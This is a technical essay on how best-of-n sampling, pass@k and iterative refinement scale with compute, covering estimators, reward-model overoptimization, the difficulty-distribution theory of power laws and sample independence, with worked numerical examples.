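# Which measurements separate the theories of best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement

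## What is measured, and when a curve tests a theory

Best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement are two ways to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers to the same question, and a separate scorer picks the one to return. In iterative refinement, the model generates one answer and then revises it in successive rounds. Both use more computation than a single answer, so researchers plot performance against the number of samples or rounds. Several theories explain the shape of these plots. Many of them fit the same published curves, so fitting those curves is no reason to prefer one of these theories over another.

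### One problem, eight answers

Suppose we ask a model eight times for the sum of all positive divisors of 60, which is 168. A reward model (a second model trained to rate answers) scores each answer.

| Answer | Final value | Proxy score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 0.42 | no |
| 2 | 168 | 0.78 | yes |
| 3 | 180 | 0.35 | no |
| 4 | 168 | 0.71 | yes |
| 5 | 108 | 0.93 | no |
| 6 | 168 | 0.66 | yes |
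| 7 | 144 | 0.51 | no |
| 8 | 120 | 0.20 | no |

Best-of-8 returns answer 5, which has the top score but is wrong because it leaves out 60 itself. Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most common final value, here 168 with three votes. Refinement would start from a single answer, such as answer 1, which gives 108, and ask the model to check it. A round of refinement can correct 108 by adding the missing 60, but it can also replace a correct 168 with a wrong value.

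The unmodified model that wrote all eight answers is the reference policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever produces the outputs). The scorer's number is the proxy reward. The last column is the gold reward, the score or label that an experiment treats as the truth. It can be something other than a mark of right or wrong, and it may not be especially accurate. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold standard in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxies on its labels.

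Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. If one fresh attempt solves a problem with probability p, the single-attempt success rate, then k independent attempts solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, and putting the observed 3/8 in its place gives an answer that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and noise in the estimate therefore inflates the expected failure rate. The standard remedy comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw m answers per problem, with m at least k, count the c correct ones, and average over problems the quantity

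pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the m are all wrong. For the divisor problem at k = 3 it is 10/56, so the estimate is 0.82, against 0.76 from the naive formula. Chen and colleagues used m = 200 for k up to 100. The estimator needs independent draws and, for a stable value, an m that is large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

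The same pool gives the accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to 8. If its m answers are ranked from lowest score to highest and n of them are drawn at random, the probability that the answer at rank j has the highest score in the draw is C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(m, n). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula for real pools in *Whether or Where?*. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by a hundred doesn't change the probabilities. The correct answers are at ranks 5, 6 and 7.

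| n or k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.375 | 0.643 | 0.821 | 0.929 | 0.982 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| best-of-n accuracy | 0.375 | 0.536 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 |

The overoptimization peak n\* is the n at which gold reward or accuracy is highest, after which more samples lower it. Here it is 3. A second sample helps because a correct answer outscores a wrong one in 12 of the 15 possible pairings. By n = 8, the draw always includes answer 5, which is wrong but has the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses n\* for a different quantity, the approximate number of samples at which the best wrong score catches up with the best right one. Accuracy need not be highest there. A reported curve that is still rising at the edge of its pool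 may also turn down just beyond it, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule this out.

Two further quantities describe how hard best-of-n selects. The first, KL divergence, measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the reference policy, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected answers. For best-of-n the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0 at n = 1, 1.2 at n = 8, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that the true value is slightly smaller because a language model can produce the same text twice.

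Win rate is the probability that a selected answer beats a fresh answer from the reference policy, and it depends on the judge. If the proxy is the judge, the win rate is n/(n + 1), because the fresh answer and the n candidates are n + 1 draws from one distribution, and the fresh one ranks first with probability 1/(n + 1). Repeated texts lower the win rate slightly. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the shortfall by (n − 1)δ/2, where δ is the largest probability that the reference policy gives to any single answer. If the gold reward is the judge, no such formula exists, because the win rate depends on how well the proxy tracks the gold reward.

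"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, which is pass@k. In the theory of reward-model error, it concerns how probable good answers are under the reference policy compared with some better policy. The subtitle of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this second sense. A model can have high pass@k and poor coverage in the second sense, because ten thousand draws will turn up answers that are individually very improbable. The terms "pass@k" and "coverage coefficient" distinguish the two meanings.

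### What there is to explain

Failure rates on benchmarks fall roughly as a power law in k. On a single problem the chance that k attempts all fail shrinks by the same factor with each extra attempt, which is exponential decay. Benchmark averages fall much more slowly. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems from the MATH benchmark, the failure rate went from 17.1% at 100 attempts to 1.56% at 10,000, so a hundred times the attempts bought an elevenfold cut. Had every problem shared one value of p, that step would have left a failure rate below one in 10^76. (Brown and colleagues fitted their power law to the logarithm of pass@k, which comes to nearly the same thing once failures are rare.)

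Gold reward under best-of-n often rises and then falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept rising with n while the gold reward began to fall. A theory also has to account for cases without a fall. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and reward models plateaued on MATH, rising only from 40.50% to 41.41% between 100 and 10,000 samples. One of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested was still improving at n = 256, the limit of their pool.

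Refinement tends to gain accuracy in its early rounds and then level off. Each round starts from the previous answer, so the rounds are not independent samples and the pass@k formula does not apply to them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such history-dependent methods from its forecasts. A plateau could mean that the model has fixed every error it can recognise, or that each round now breaks as many right answers as it fixes, and total accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

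### Five grades of evidence

Evidence for a theory of these curves comes in five grades, which differ in what could have gone wrong for the theory.

The weakest test is an identity, a relation that must hold by algebra. Suppose a laboratory plots best-of-1 accuracy against pass@1 for forty models and finds every point on the diagonal. With one answer there is nothing to select, so the two values must be equal, and a point off the diagonal would indicate a bug. The proxy-judged win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an identity. Identities rest on assumptions, such as independent samples, and a measured departure can show that an assumption is false. But an identity holds under every theory that shares its assumptions, so agreement with it doesn't favor any of those theories.

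Fitting a curve to the same data is a slightly stricter test. Suppose accuracy at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 is 30, 38, 44, 48 and 50%, and let m be the number of doublings, from 0 to 4. Under a theory of overoptimization, the proposed curve is 30 + 9m − m², which passes through all five points and peaks between n = 16 and n = 32. Under a theory of saturation, it is 54.5 − 24.5 × 0.655^m, which comes within half a point of each value and never peaks. Each curve has three adjustable constants, so five smoothly rising points were unlikely to rule out either theory, and the fit doesn't show whether more samples will reduce accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the general point that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

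A held-out forecast tests a curve, with its constants fixed, against measurements from a range that wasn't used to choose those constants. At n = 256, the overoptimization curve predicts 38% and the saturation curve predicts 54%. A measurement of 53% would refute the overoptimization curve, at least in that form. Gao and colleagues ran a real test of this kind when they chose a formula for gold reward from data up to n = 1,000 and then measured up to n = 60,000. Even a successful forecast supports only the formula, so two theories that propose different causes but give the same formula pass or fail together.

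A transfer prediction takes its parameters from a separate measurement and fits nothing to the curve. Suppose a researcher knows from last month's runs that half the problems on a benchmark have a single-attempt success rate of 0.5 and half have a rate of 0.02. If attempts are independent, pass@10 should be 1 − ½(0.5^10) − ½(0.98^10), or 59%. She then draws ten new attempts per problem. If she gets 45%, she has no constant to adjust to explain the difference, so either the rates have changed or the attempts are not independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derived the exponent of the power law from the distribution of single-attempt success rates and found close agreement with the exponent fitted directly. But both exponents came from the same success counts, so part of the agreement follows arithmetically from the shared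 data.

An intervention changes one cause to test a theory's prediction of how the curve will respond. If accuracy peaks at n = 16 and one theory attributes the later decline to a scorer that overrates long answers, the intervention is to correct the scores for length while keeping the answers fixed. That theory implies that the peak will move to a larger n or disappear, while a rival that attributes the decline to another flaw in the scorer implies that the peak will stay near 16. This is the most informative grade of test when the change is confined to one cause, which is hard to arrange. Gui and colleagues held 256 answers per problem fixed and removed the question from the input of a reward model called Tulu. The accuracy peak moved from n = 64, where the later decline was within noise, to n = 4, followed by a clear drop of six percentage points. This change could not be attributed to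 the missing question alone, because the new input also had a different chat format. When they hid the question but kept the original format, the peak was at n = 96, with no reliable decline after it.

The order is rough, because a forecast over a sixtyfold range can test a theory more severely than an intervention that changes three things at once.

### Why a high R² seldom separates theories

R² is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that a fitted curve accounts for, and a perfect fit has an R² of 1. Even a value of 0.99 is seldom decisive, because smooth functions that rise together over a narrow range are nearly linear in one another, and fitting adjusts the slope and intercept to match the data.

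A law in which performance grows with log x is hard to distinguish from one in which it grows with the square root of log x, even with data from x = 600 to x = 300,000. Over that range, log x goes from 6.40 to 12.61 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. If the square-root law were exactly true and the measurements had no noise, a straight line in log x, fitted at points evenly spaced in log x, would still have an R² of 0.998. A suitable line differs from the square-root curve by at most about 2% of the total rise, which is 0.4 points if accuracy climbs by 20 points over the range. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 500 problems is 2.2 points, and reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 62,000 problems.

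Measuring outside the range takes much less effort. Suppose one law is linear in the logarithm of x, the other is linear in the square root of that logarithm, and both give 40% at x = 600 and 60% at x = 300,000. At x = 1,000,000,000 the first gives 86% and the second 80%. At x = 10 they give 27% and 20%. Measuring at x = 10 therefore separates the laws just as well as measuring at x = 1,000,000,000 and takes almost no effort, provided that both theories claim to hold there.

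Adding more points within the same range helps less than it seems to. Every entry in the pass@k row of the divisor example follows from one count, three correct out of eight. Kazdan and colleagues prove that for any single problem with some right and some wrong answers, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. But a regression through a hundred values of k treats them as a hundred independent observations. When they fitted straight lines on log-log axes to small samples and extended them to larger k, the forecasts were poor, and some gave impossible pass rates above 1.

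They also describe how a curve can fit well and still give the wrong exponent. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is the sum of two power laws, such as 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2. The first term is larger up to about k = 56, and the slope between k = 1 and k = 10 gives an exponent of about 0.92. At large k the second term dominates, and the exponent is 0.2. Extending the early slope to 10,000 attempts would give a failure rate about one-thirtieth of the true value.

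## Pass@k explained by the spread of problem difficulty

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the average failure rates that Brown and colleagues measured across benchmarks fall roughly as a power law. The leading explanation is that problems differ enormously in difficulty. A benchmark usually contains some problems that the model almost never solves, and these keep the average high long after the model has solved the rest. Pass@k doesn't use a scorer to choose among attempts, so the explanation doesn't need to account for wrong choices.

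### From exponential decay to a power law

Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates across the problems of a benchmark. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the part of f near zero, the hard tail, matters. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose the tail has the form f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. If b = 1, the density is flat near zero. If b is smaller, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, which means the benchmark has many nearly impossible problems.

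The failure rate follows from a change of variable, which Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) set out in *More Bang for the Buck*. Put p = z/k. Then (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z) as k grows, p^(b−1) becomes z^(b−1)·k^(1−b), and dp becomes dz/k. Collecting the powers of k gives

F(k) ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ, the gamma function, is the standard name for the integral.

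A rougher argument gives almost the same answer. After k attempts, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The share of problems with p below 1/k is (C/b)·k^(−b). The exact result is that share multiplied by Γ(b + 1), which is between 0.88 and 1 when b is between 0 and 1. So the failure rate at k = 1,000 is close to the share of problems that the model solves less than once in a thousand tries on average.

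Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild regularity conditions: if the failure rate follows k^(−b) at large k, the density must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. (Like Brown and colleagues, they work with the logarithm of pass@k.)

Three imaginary benchmarks, all with a pass@1 of 0.5, show how much the tail matters. On the first, every problem has p = 0.5, so the failure rate is 2^(−k). On the second, p is uniform between 0 and 1, so the failure rate is 1/(k + 1). On the third, p follows a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, and the failure rate is close to 1/√(πk).

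| k | Every p = 0.5 | p uniform | p from Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.091 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

The uniform benchmark has b = 1 and the Beta benchmark has b = ½. All three would score the same on a pass@1 leaderboard.

### What the theorem leaves to experiment

If attempts are independent and each problem has a fixed p, the link between the hard tail and the exponent is a mathematical result that no experiment can refute. Experiments can test whether real benchmarks have a tail of this shape. The theorem doesn't explain why they should have one.

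A pass@k curve alone is a weak test even of the shape. The failure rates at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on are the successive moments of 1 − p, and these moments completely determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Any curve that could be an average of exponentials therefore has a difficulty distribution that reproduces it exactly. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) proposes recovering the difficulty distribution from a measured curve with an inverse Laplace transform. This is a sensible way to describe a benchmark, but the recovered distribution can't count as evidence for the theory.

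Levi derives the same power law by assuming that a model has memorized every answer, but that each attempt to recall one fails with a probability that varies from item to item. Levi draws these error probabilities from a Beta(α, β) distribution, so the failure rate falls as k^(−β) and β corresponds to b. Fitting this form to Brown and colleagues' curves gave a β of about 0.35 and an α between 2 and 20.

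The formula that Levi fits also includes a ceiling, the highest pass@k the model can reach. If the ceiling is below 1, the failure rate eventually levels off, whereas under the pure power law of Schaeffer and colleagues it keeps falling towards zero. Levelling off would not rule out the theory of difficulty, which can produce the same result if some problems have a p of exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues tried a version that includes such problems. They are hard to identify in practice, because a problem with p = 0.000001 will usually also go unsolved in ten thousand attempts.

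So the memorization model proposes a cause for the spread of difficulty but no measurement that would reveal it. Levi trained a small image generator to reconstruct pictures of clothing, counted a reconstruction as a failure if its error exceeded a threshold, and reported agreement with the predicted curves. This shows that recall errors can produce such curves, but not whether they produce the ones from language models. Levi also matched the language-model curves at large k with a formula in which every problem has the same p and the attempts are correlated, so the fits can't establish that difficulty varies.

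### What further training does to the exponent

The theories' predictions differ more clearly when training continues. In the difficulty theory, the effect depends on how training changes small success rates. If it multiplies all of them by ten, the problems now below some small rate x are those that were below x/10, so the tail keeps its exponent. With b = 0.35, the failure rate at every large k falls to 10^(−0.35), or 45%, of its old value, and its line on a log-log plot moves down without changing slope.

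The slope changes if training changes the rates on very hard problems by a different factor than on moderately hard ones. If it turns each small rate p into p^c, the exponent becomes b/c. With c = ½, a rate of 0.0001 rises a hundredfold to 0.01 while a rate of 0.01 rises only tenfold to 0.1, and the exponent doubles. With c = 2, rates fall by the largest factor on the hardest problems, and the exponent halves. These outcomes all fit the theory, provided that any change in the exponent matches a change in the measured tail.

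Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a definite direction from a model simple enough to solve. A frozen network turns each input into a list of features, and training fits only a linear function of those features. The correct value for an input isn't a fixed number. It varies around a mean with a variance proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the input's "precision", and inputs with low precision are the hard ones. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the correct value lands within a small tolerance of the model's prediction. (With a language model the randomness is in the answers and the target stays fixed, but Levi argues that this difference affects only constants.)

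If the prediction is exactly at the mean, the chance of success on a hard input is proportional to √τ, where τ is the precision, because a wider bell curve is lower at its centre. Levi chooses a distribution in which the share of inputs with precision below t is proportional to t^(β/2). The share with a success rate below x is then proportional to x^β, and the failure rate falls as k^(−β).

An undertrained model's prediction is off-centre, so inputs that should be manageable behave like hard ones. Levi shows that this adds another power law, k^(−γ), where γ is roughly inversely proportional to the model's average squared error. At large k, the smaller of γ and β determines the slope. As the amount of training data N grows, the error shrinks and γ rises, so the measured exponent rises until it reaches β and stays there. Once N is far above the number of features, the error falls as 1/N, so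 γ should grow roughly in proportion to N. More data continues to lower the failure rate even after the slope stops changing.

Levi looked for this pattern in simulations and in two other settings. The first used a linear classifier on features of CIFAR-10H, a set of small images, each labelled by many people. Disagreement among the labellers set the variance of each correct value. The exponent rose with N and levelled off. But Levi generated the individual draws from bell curves, as the theory assumes, so this is a simulation with realistic difficulties rather than a test on real attempts.

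The other experiment trained Flan-T5-small to solve GSM8K problems (school mathematics) using solutions written by the larger Flan-T5-XL. The training sets ranged from 10 to 6,309 questions, with one solution for each. Again the exponent rose and then levelled off. The rise supports the theory because it might not have appeared. The plateau is weaker evidence because Levi fitted it with β − Δ/(1 + cN^ν), which has adjustable constants, instead of the smaller-of-two rule that the theory derives. A small student model may also stop improving because it is small, and Levi accepts that the height of the plateau could depend on the architecture. I think the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the shape of the curve was fitted to the data.

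The theory is also difficult to apply to large models. Its account of training error assumes that β is above 2, because otherwise the average variance is infinite, but the exponent fitted to language models is near 0.35. Levi argues that the pass@k exponents still hold when β is below 2. If so, 0.35 could be either the permanent limit β or the temporary γ of a model with more to learn, and only further training would show which.

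Reinforcement learning seems to move the exponent in the opposite direction. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more probable. The researchers compared many rules for weighting the attempts. To track diversity, they fitted pass@k = exp(−a(k + c)^(−b)) to results on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. During training, b fell under every rule except those built around pass@k.

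This may be because a common rule weights each problem in proportion to p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when p is near zero. The model therefore improves on problems it already solves fairly often, but the hardest problems have little influence on its training. One pass@k rule credits a correct attempt only when it is the sole success in its group, which shifts the influence towards hard problems.

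However, the fitted b can fall even if the hard tail hasn't changed. Suppose that, on the uniform benchmark, training raises every p above 0.1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The density near zero is the same, so the exponent at large k is still 1, but the average slope between k = 1 and k = 10 falls from 0.74 to 0.18. The shift c in the fitted formula can absorb some of this effect, and whether it absorbs enough depends on the range of k. Decugis and colleagues emphasize results up to pass@100, where problems with p far below 0.01 are still rarely solved.

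| Account | Exponent as training continues | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of difficulty | Changes only if the hard tail changes shape | The exponent at large k moves while separately measured small success rates keep their distribution |
| Memorization model | No prediction, since all items are already memorized | None from training |
| Linear model | Rises with training data, then stays at β | The exponent falls as a fixed architecture learns from more labelled data |
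| Exponent as a measure of diversity in reinforcement learning | Falls, unless the weighting rewards pass@k | An ordinary weighting raises the exponent |

The reinforcement-learning result rules out the general claim that more training of any kind steepens the curve. It doesn't refute the linear model, because that model describes learning from new labelled examples.

### Two exponents from the same counts

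Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory of difficulty on Brown and colleagues' data, using attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 problems from MATH. They first plotted a curve for each problem and found exponential decay. Their method nearly guarantees this result, because they computed each curve from the number of successes on that problem using the standard pass@k formula. Any curve computed this way decays almost exponentially, whatever order the successes came in.

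They then estimated the power-law exponent in two ways. In the first, ordinary regression, they averaged pass@k over the problems at many values of k and fit a straight line on log-log axes. In the second, they fit a distribution to the 128 success rates and read the exponent from its behaviour near zero. They used the Kumaraswamy distribution, a relative of the Beta, with an added scale parameter because the highest success rate was usually nearer 0.01 or 0.1 than 1. To account for problems with no successes, they required the fitted distribution to put the right share of problems below the smallest rate they could measure.

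The two exponents would not have agreed so closely if the family of distributions had been badly wrong near zero, so comparing them tested the assumed shape to some extent. But both exponents come from the same data, so the result counts as a fitted curve rather than a transfer prediction.

Kazdan and colleagues give a rule for computing each pass@k estimate for a problem from the previous one. If c of m attempts succeed, the estimate at k + 1 equals the estimate at k plus c/(m − k) times the estimated failure rate at k. In the divisor example, going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds 3/7 × 0.625, raising the estimate from 0.375 to 0.643.

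Ordinary regression also ignores differences in the estimates' reliability. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, Kazdan and colleagues' formulas give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the estimate at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. They also criticize the distributional method, which sorts success rates into bins of unequal width. When they tried it on synthetic data with uniform difficulty, it put too much weight near zero, the region that determines the exponent.

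Schaeffer and colleagues tested the distributional method on synthetic data with a known exponent, and its relative error was about a tenth of that of regression. This supports the estimator but doesn't show whether real benchmarks have power-law tails. The same theory also fits data on repeated attempts to get past models' safety training, including data from one model that had no hard tail and whose failure rate fell faster than any power law.

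### Forecasts from small budgets

Kazdan and colleagues then made held-out forecasts of pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. They used stored data with 10,000 attempts at each problem and fit a difficulty distribution to a small part of it. The problems came from MATH, a set of programming contests and a set of safety tests, with three to six models for each set. One set of forecasts used 10,000 attempts in total, about 78 for each of 128 problems.

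Their method assumes that p follows a Beta distribution and fits it directly to the counts, so a problem with no successes needs no special treatment. It gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts, because easy problems contain almost no information about pass@k at large k.

The new method's forecasts were closer to the reference values than either competing method's. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, extended to make forecasts, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of its competitors'. In a synthetic example with 64 problems of uniformly distributed difficulty and 256 attempts in total, split equally among the problems, the Beta method had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points at k = 1,000, compared with 17 points for the older distributional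 method. This example favors the Beta method because the uniform distribution is a special case of the Beta distribution.

The success of these forecasts is the strongest evidence so far for the theory of difficulty, because they could have failed. Making 78 attempts per problem gives little information about success rates far below 0.01, while pass@1,000 depends on rates near 0.001. The forecasts worked because the distribution of success rates roughly followed a Beta distribution at these low rates too.

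The Beta method's win over regression doesn't show that it would beat the power law that people want to explain. The formula Kazdan and colleagues give for the regression makes the logarithm of pass@k a straight line in log k, and a rising line of that kind eventually predicts a pass rate above 1. Brown and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because it makes the negative logarithm of pass@k a power law.

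The test also can't rule out Levi's memorization model, which uses a Beta distribution too and so would make the same forecasts. The reference values come from applying the standard formula to success counts, and that formula assumes that attempts are independent. If they aren't, the forecast and the reference value could share the error.

### Where the power law has to end

Ten thousand attempts can't resolve success rates below about 0.0001, as Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge. A problem with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in that many attempts, and even one with p = 0.0003 has a 5% chance. The theorem is about the limit as p approaches zero, so the data can support a power law over the observed range but not in the limit.

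The failure rate on a finite benchmark can't follow a power law forever. It is an average of finitely many exponentials, and once k is large enough, only the hardest solvable problem contributes to the decline. The curve is then exponential again, and it falls toward zero, or toward a positive constant if some problems are impossible.

Since the failure rate at k is close to the share of problems with p below 1/k, the power law ends and exponential decay returns when about one solvable problem remains unsolved. On 128 problems of uniform difficulty, the hardest has p of around 1/128, so exponential decay returns after a hundred or so attempts. If the density is instead 0.35·p^(−0.65), which has b = 0.35, the hardest of 128 problems has p of around one in a million. An experiment with 10,000 attempts would stop well before that power law ends.

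But the far end of a measured curve can depend on very few problems long before then. Brown and colleagues' failure rate of 1.56% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 10,000 attempts corresponds to two unsolved problems out of 128. The average exponent between 100 and 10,000 attempts is 0.52. It would have been 0.43 if chance had left three problems unsolved, and 0.67 if it had left one. An exponent reported to two decimal places deserves some suspicion when the benchmark is this small, and adding problems would help more than adding attempts at the same ones.

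### Removing the hardest problems

The sharpest test is to remove the problems that supposedly cause the power law. An experimenter would measure each problem's success rate p, remove the problems below a chosen threshold, and predict the pass@k curve for the rest from their measured rates, without fitting any constants. This would combine a transfer prediction with an intervention.

The predicted change is large. Take the density 0.35·p^(−0.65) again and remove every problem with p below 0.01, which is 20% of them.

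| k | Failure rate, all problems | Failure rate, problems with p of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 24% |
| 100 | 18% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | below 0.0001% |

Removing problems with a success rate below 1% per attempt leaves only problems that fail k independent attempts with probability at most 0.99^k, so the failure rate must change from power-law to exponential decay within a few hundred attempts. If the slow decline came from correlated attempts instead, much of it would remain after those problems were removed.

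The test is only worth running with fresh attempts, because using the same counts to choose the problems and compute the new curve guarantees the predicted result. A better design would use 5,000 attempts per problem to measure p, which gives about 50 successes at the threshold, and then run new attempts in blocks of k, recording how often a whole block fails. The records must preserve the order of attempts. The data that Kazdan and colleagues describe aren't enough because they contain only the number of successes for each problem.

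Meir and colleagues studied a related procedure that gives every unsolved problem one attempt per round and discards it once the model solves it. After n rounds, the density of the remaining problems is proportional to f(p)(1 − p)^n. The factor (1 − p)^n is close to 1 when p is close to zero, so discarding solved problems should leave the exponent unchanged. If p starts with a Beta(α, β) distribution, the model solves a share α/(α + β + n) of the remaining problems in the next round, and plotting the reciprocal of this share against n gives a straight line with slope 1/α.

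Using Llama-3.1-8B on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, they obtained an exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01 from the first 15 rounds, and the slope of the failure curve at larger k was also 0.34. Both numbers apparently came from the same stored table of 100 attempts per problem, and the number of problems left after n rounds is 164 times the failure rate at n. The result was therefore a modest forecast of the curve's later part from its early part. The experiment also removed mostly easy problems, whereas the decisive test has to remove the hard tail.

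None of the experiments described above is that test. That doesn't establish that nobody has run it.

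## Whether repeated samples are independent

Explaining the power law by mixed difficulty requires assuming that attempts at the same problem are independent. If they tended to fail together, pass@k would rise more slowly than 1 − (1 − p)^k, just as it does when problems vary in difficulty, and a researcher could mistake one cause for the other. The literature is confusing on this point because papers use "correlation" to mean differences in difficulty between problems, dependence between attempts at one problem, or the concentration of a model's answers on a few values.

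Suppose a benchmark consists of two problems, and the probability that an attempt is right is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. A researcher picks a problem at random and makes two independent attempts at it. Both attempts are right or both are wrong 82% of the time, whereas two coin tosses match 50% of the time. The correlation between the attempts is 0.64, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the problems. Once we know which problem was picked, the result of the first attempt doesn't help us predict the second.

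Attempts at a problem are dependent if the result of the first helps predict the result of the second, even when we already know the problem and its success rate p. Only this kind of dependence makes the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k wrong for a single problem.

Samples can be independent even when a model's answers are concentrated. If a model answers 108 to the divisor problem 60% of the time, two independent attempts will often match, just as two tosses of a biased coin will.

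### Where dependence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text so far. If the prompt and settings stay the same, each attempt starts from the same probabilities and uses new random numbers. No information passes between attempts, so they are independent given the prompt.

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *UpSkill* that identical prompts can give "strongly correlated trajectories", especially when sampling is nearly deterministic. But nearly deterministic sampling makes answers similar by concentrating them, which pushes p towards 0 or 1 on each problem, and the formula still holds.

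Repeated samples from real systems may not be independent. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) lists hidden reuse of server state, feedback between calls and linked random-number streams as possible causes. Experimenters also create dependence deliberately. If a model writes the first half of a solution once and then finishes it ten times, a mistake in the first half can make all ten solutions wrong. Attempts are also dependent when the model is given earlier ones, and successive revisions are the extreme case.

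Varying the prompt can make repeated samples dependent, depending on how the prompts are assigned. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem, using prompts that solve it with probability 0.1 and 0.5. Assume the attempts are independent once the prompts are fixed. If a prompt is chosen at random, with equal probability, for each attempt separately, the attempts are independent and both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one prompt is chosen at random and used for both attempts, the attempts are dependent and both fail with probability (0.9² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.53.

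| How the experimenter assigns prompts | Chance that both attempts fail |
|---|---|
| One random choice, used for both attempts | 0.53 |
| A new random choice for each attempt | 0.49 |
| One attempt with each prompt | 0.45 |

The average success rate is 0.3 in every row. The two attempts are dependent if they share one randomly chosen prompt. Liu points out that they stay independent if a prompt is chosen at random for each attempt. Using each prompt once also makes the attempts independent, but their success rates then differ, which lowers the chance that both fail.

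### The effective number of samples

Let n attempts each be correct with probability s, and let ρ be the correlation between the correctness of any two of them. The variance of the number correct is the sum of n variances, each s(1 − s), and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρs(1 − s):

Var(number correct) = n·s(1 − s)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed accuracy. Independent attempts numbering n_eff would give a variance of s(1 − s)/n_eff, so the two are equal when

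n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. They use it when, for example, members of one household tend to give similar answers. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. If ρ = 0.1, ten attempts are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than ten.

Researchers usually calculate ρ from attempts pooled over many problems, so it mostly reflects differences in difficulty. With this ρ, the formula gives the precision with which attempts at one randomly chosen problem estimate accuracy on the whole benchmark. That precision is low, because one problem can't represent the rest. If the attempts are independent, however, each still counts as a full sample for estimating that problem's own p. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to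 the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling answers, and only the latter shrinks with more attempts per question.

The same arithmetic applies when models act as judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine different models were equivalent to two independent judges.

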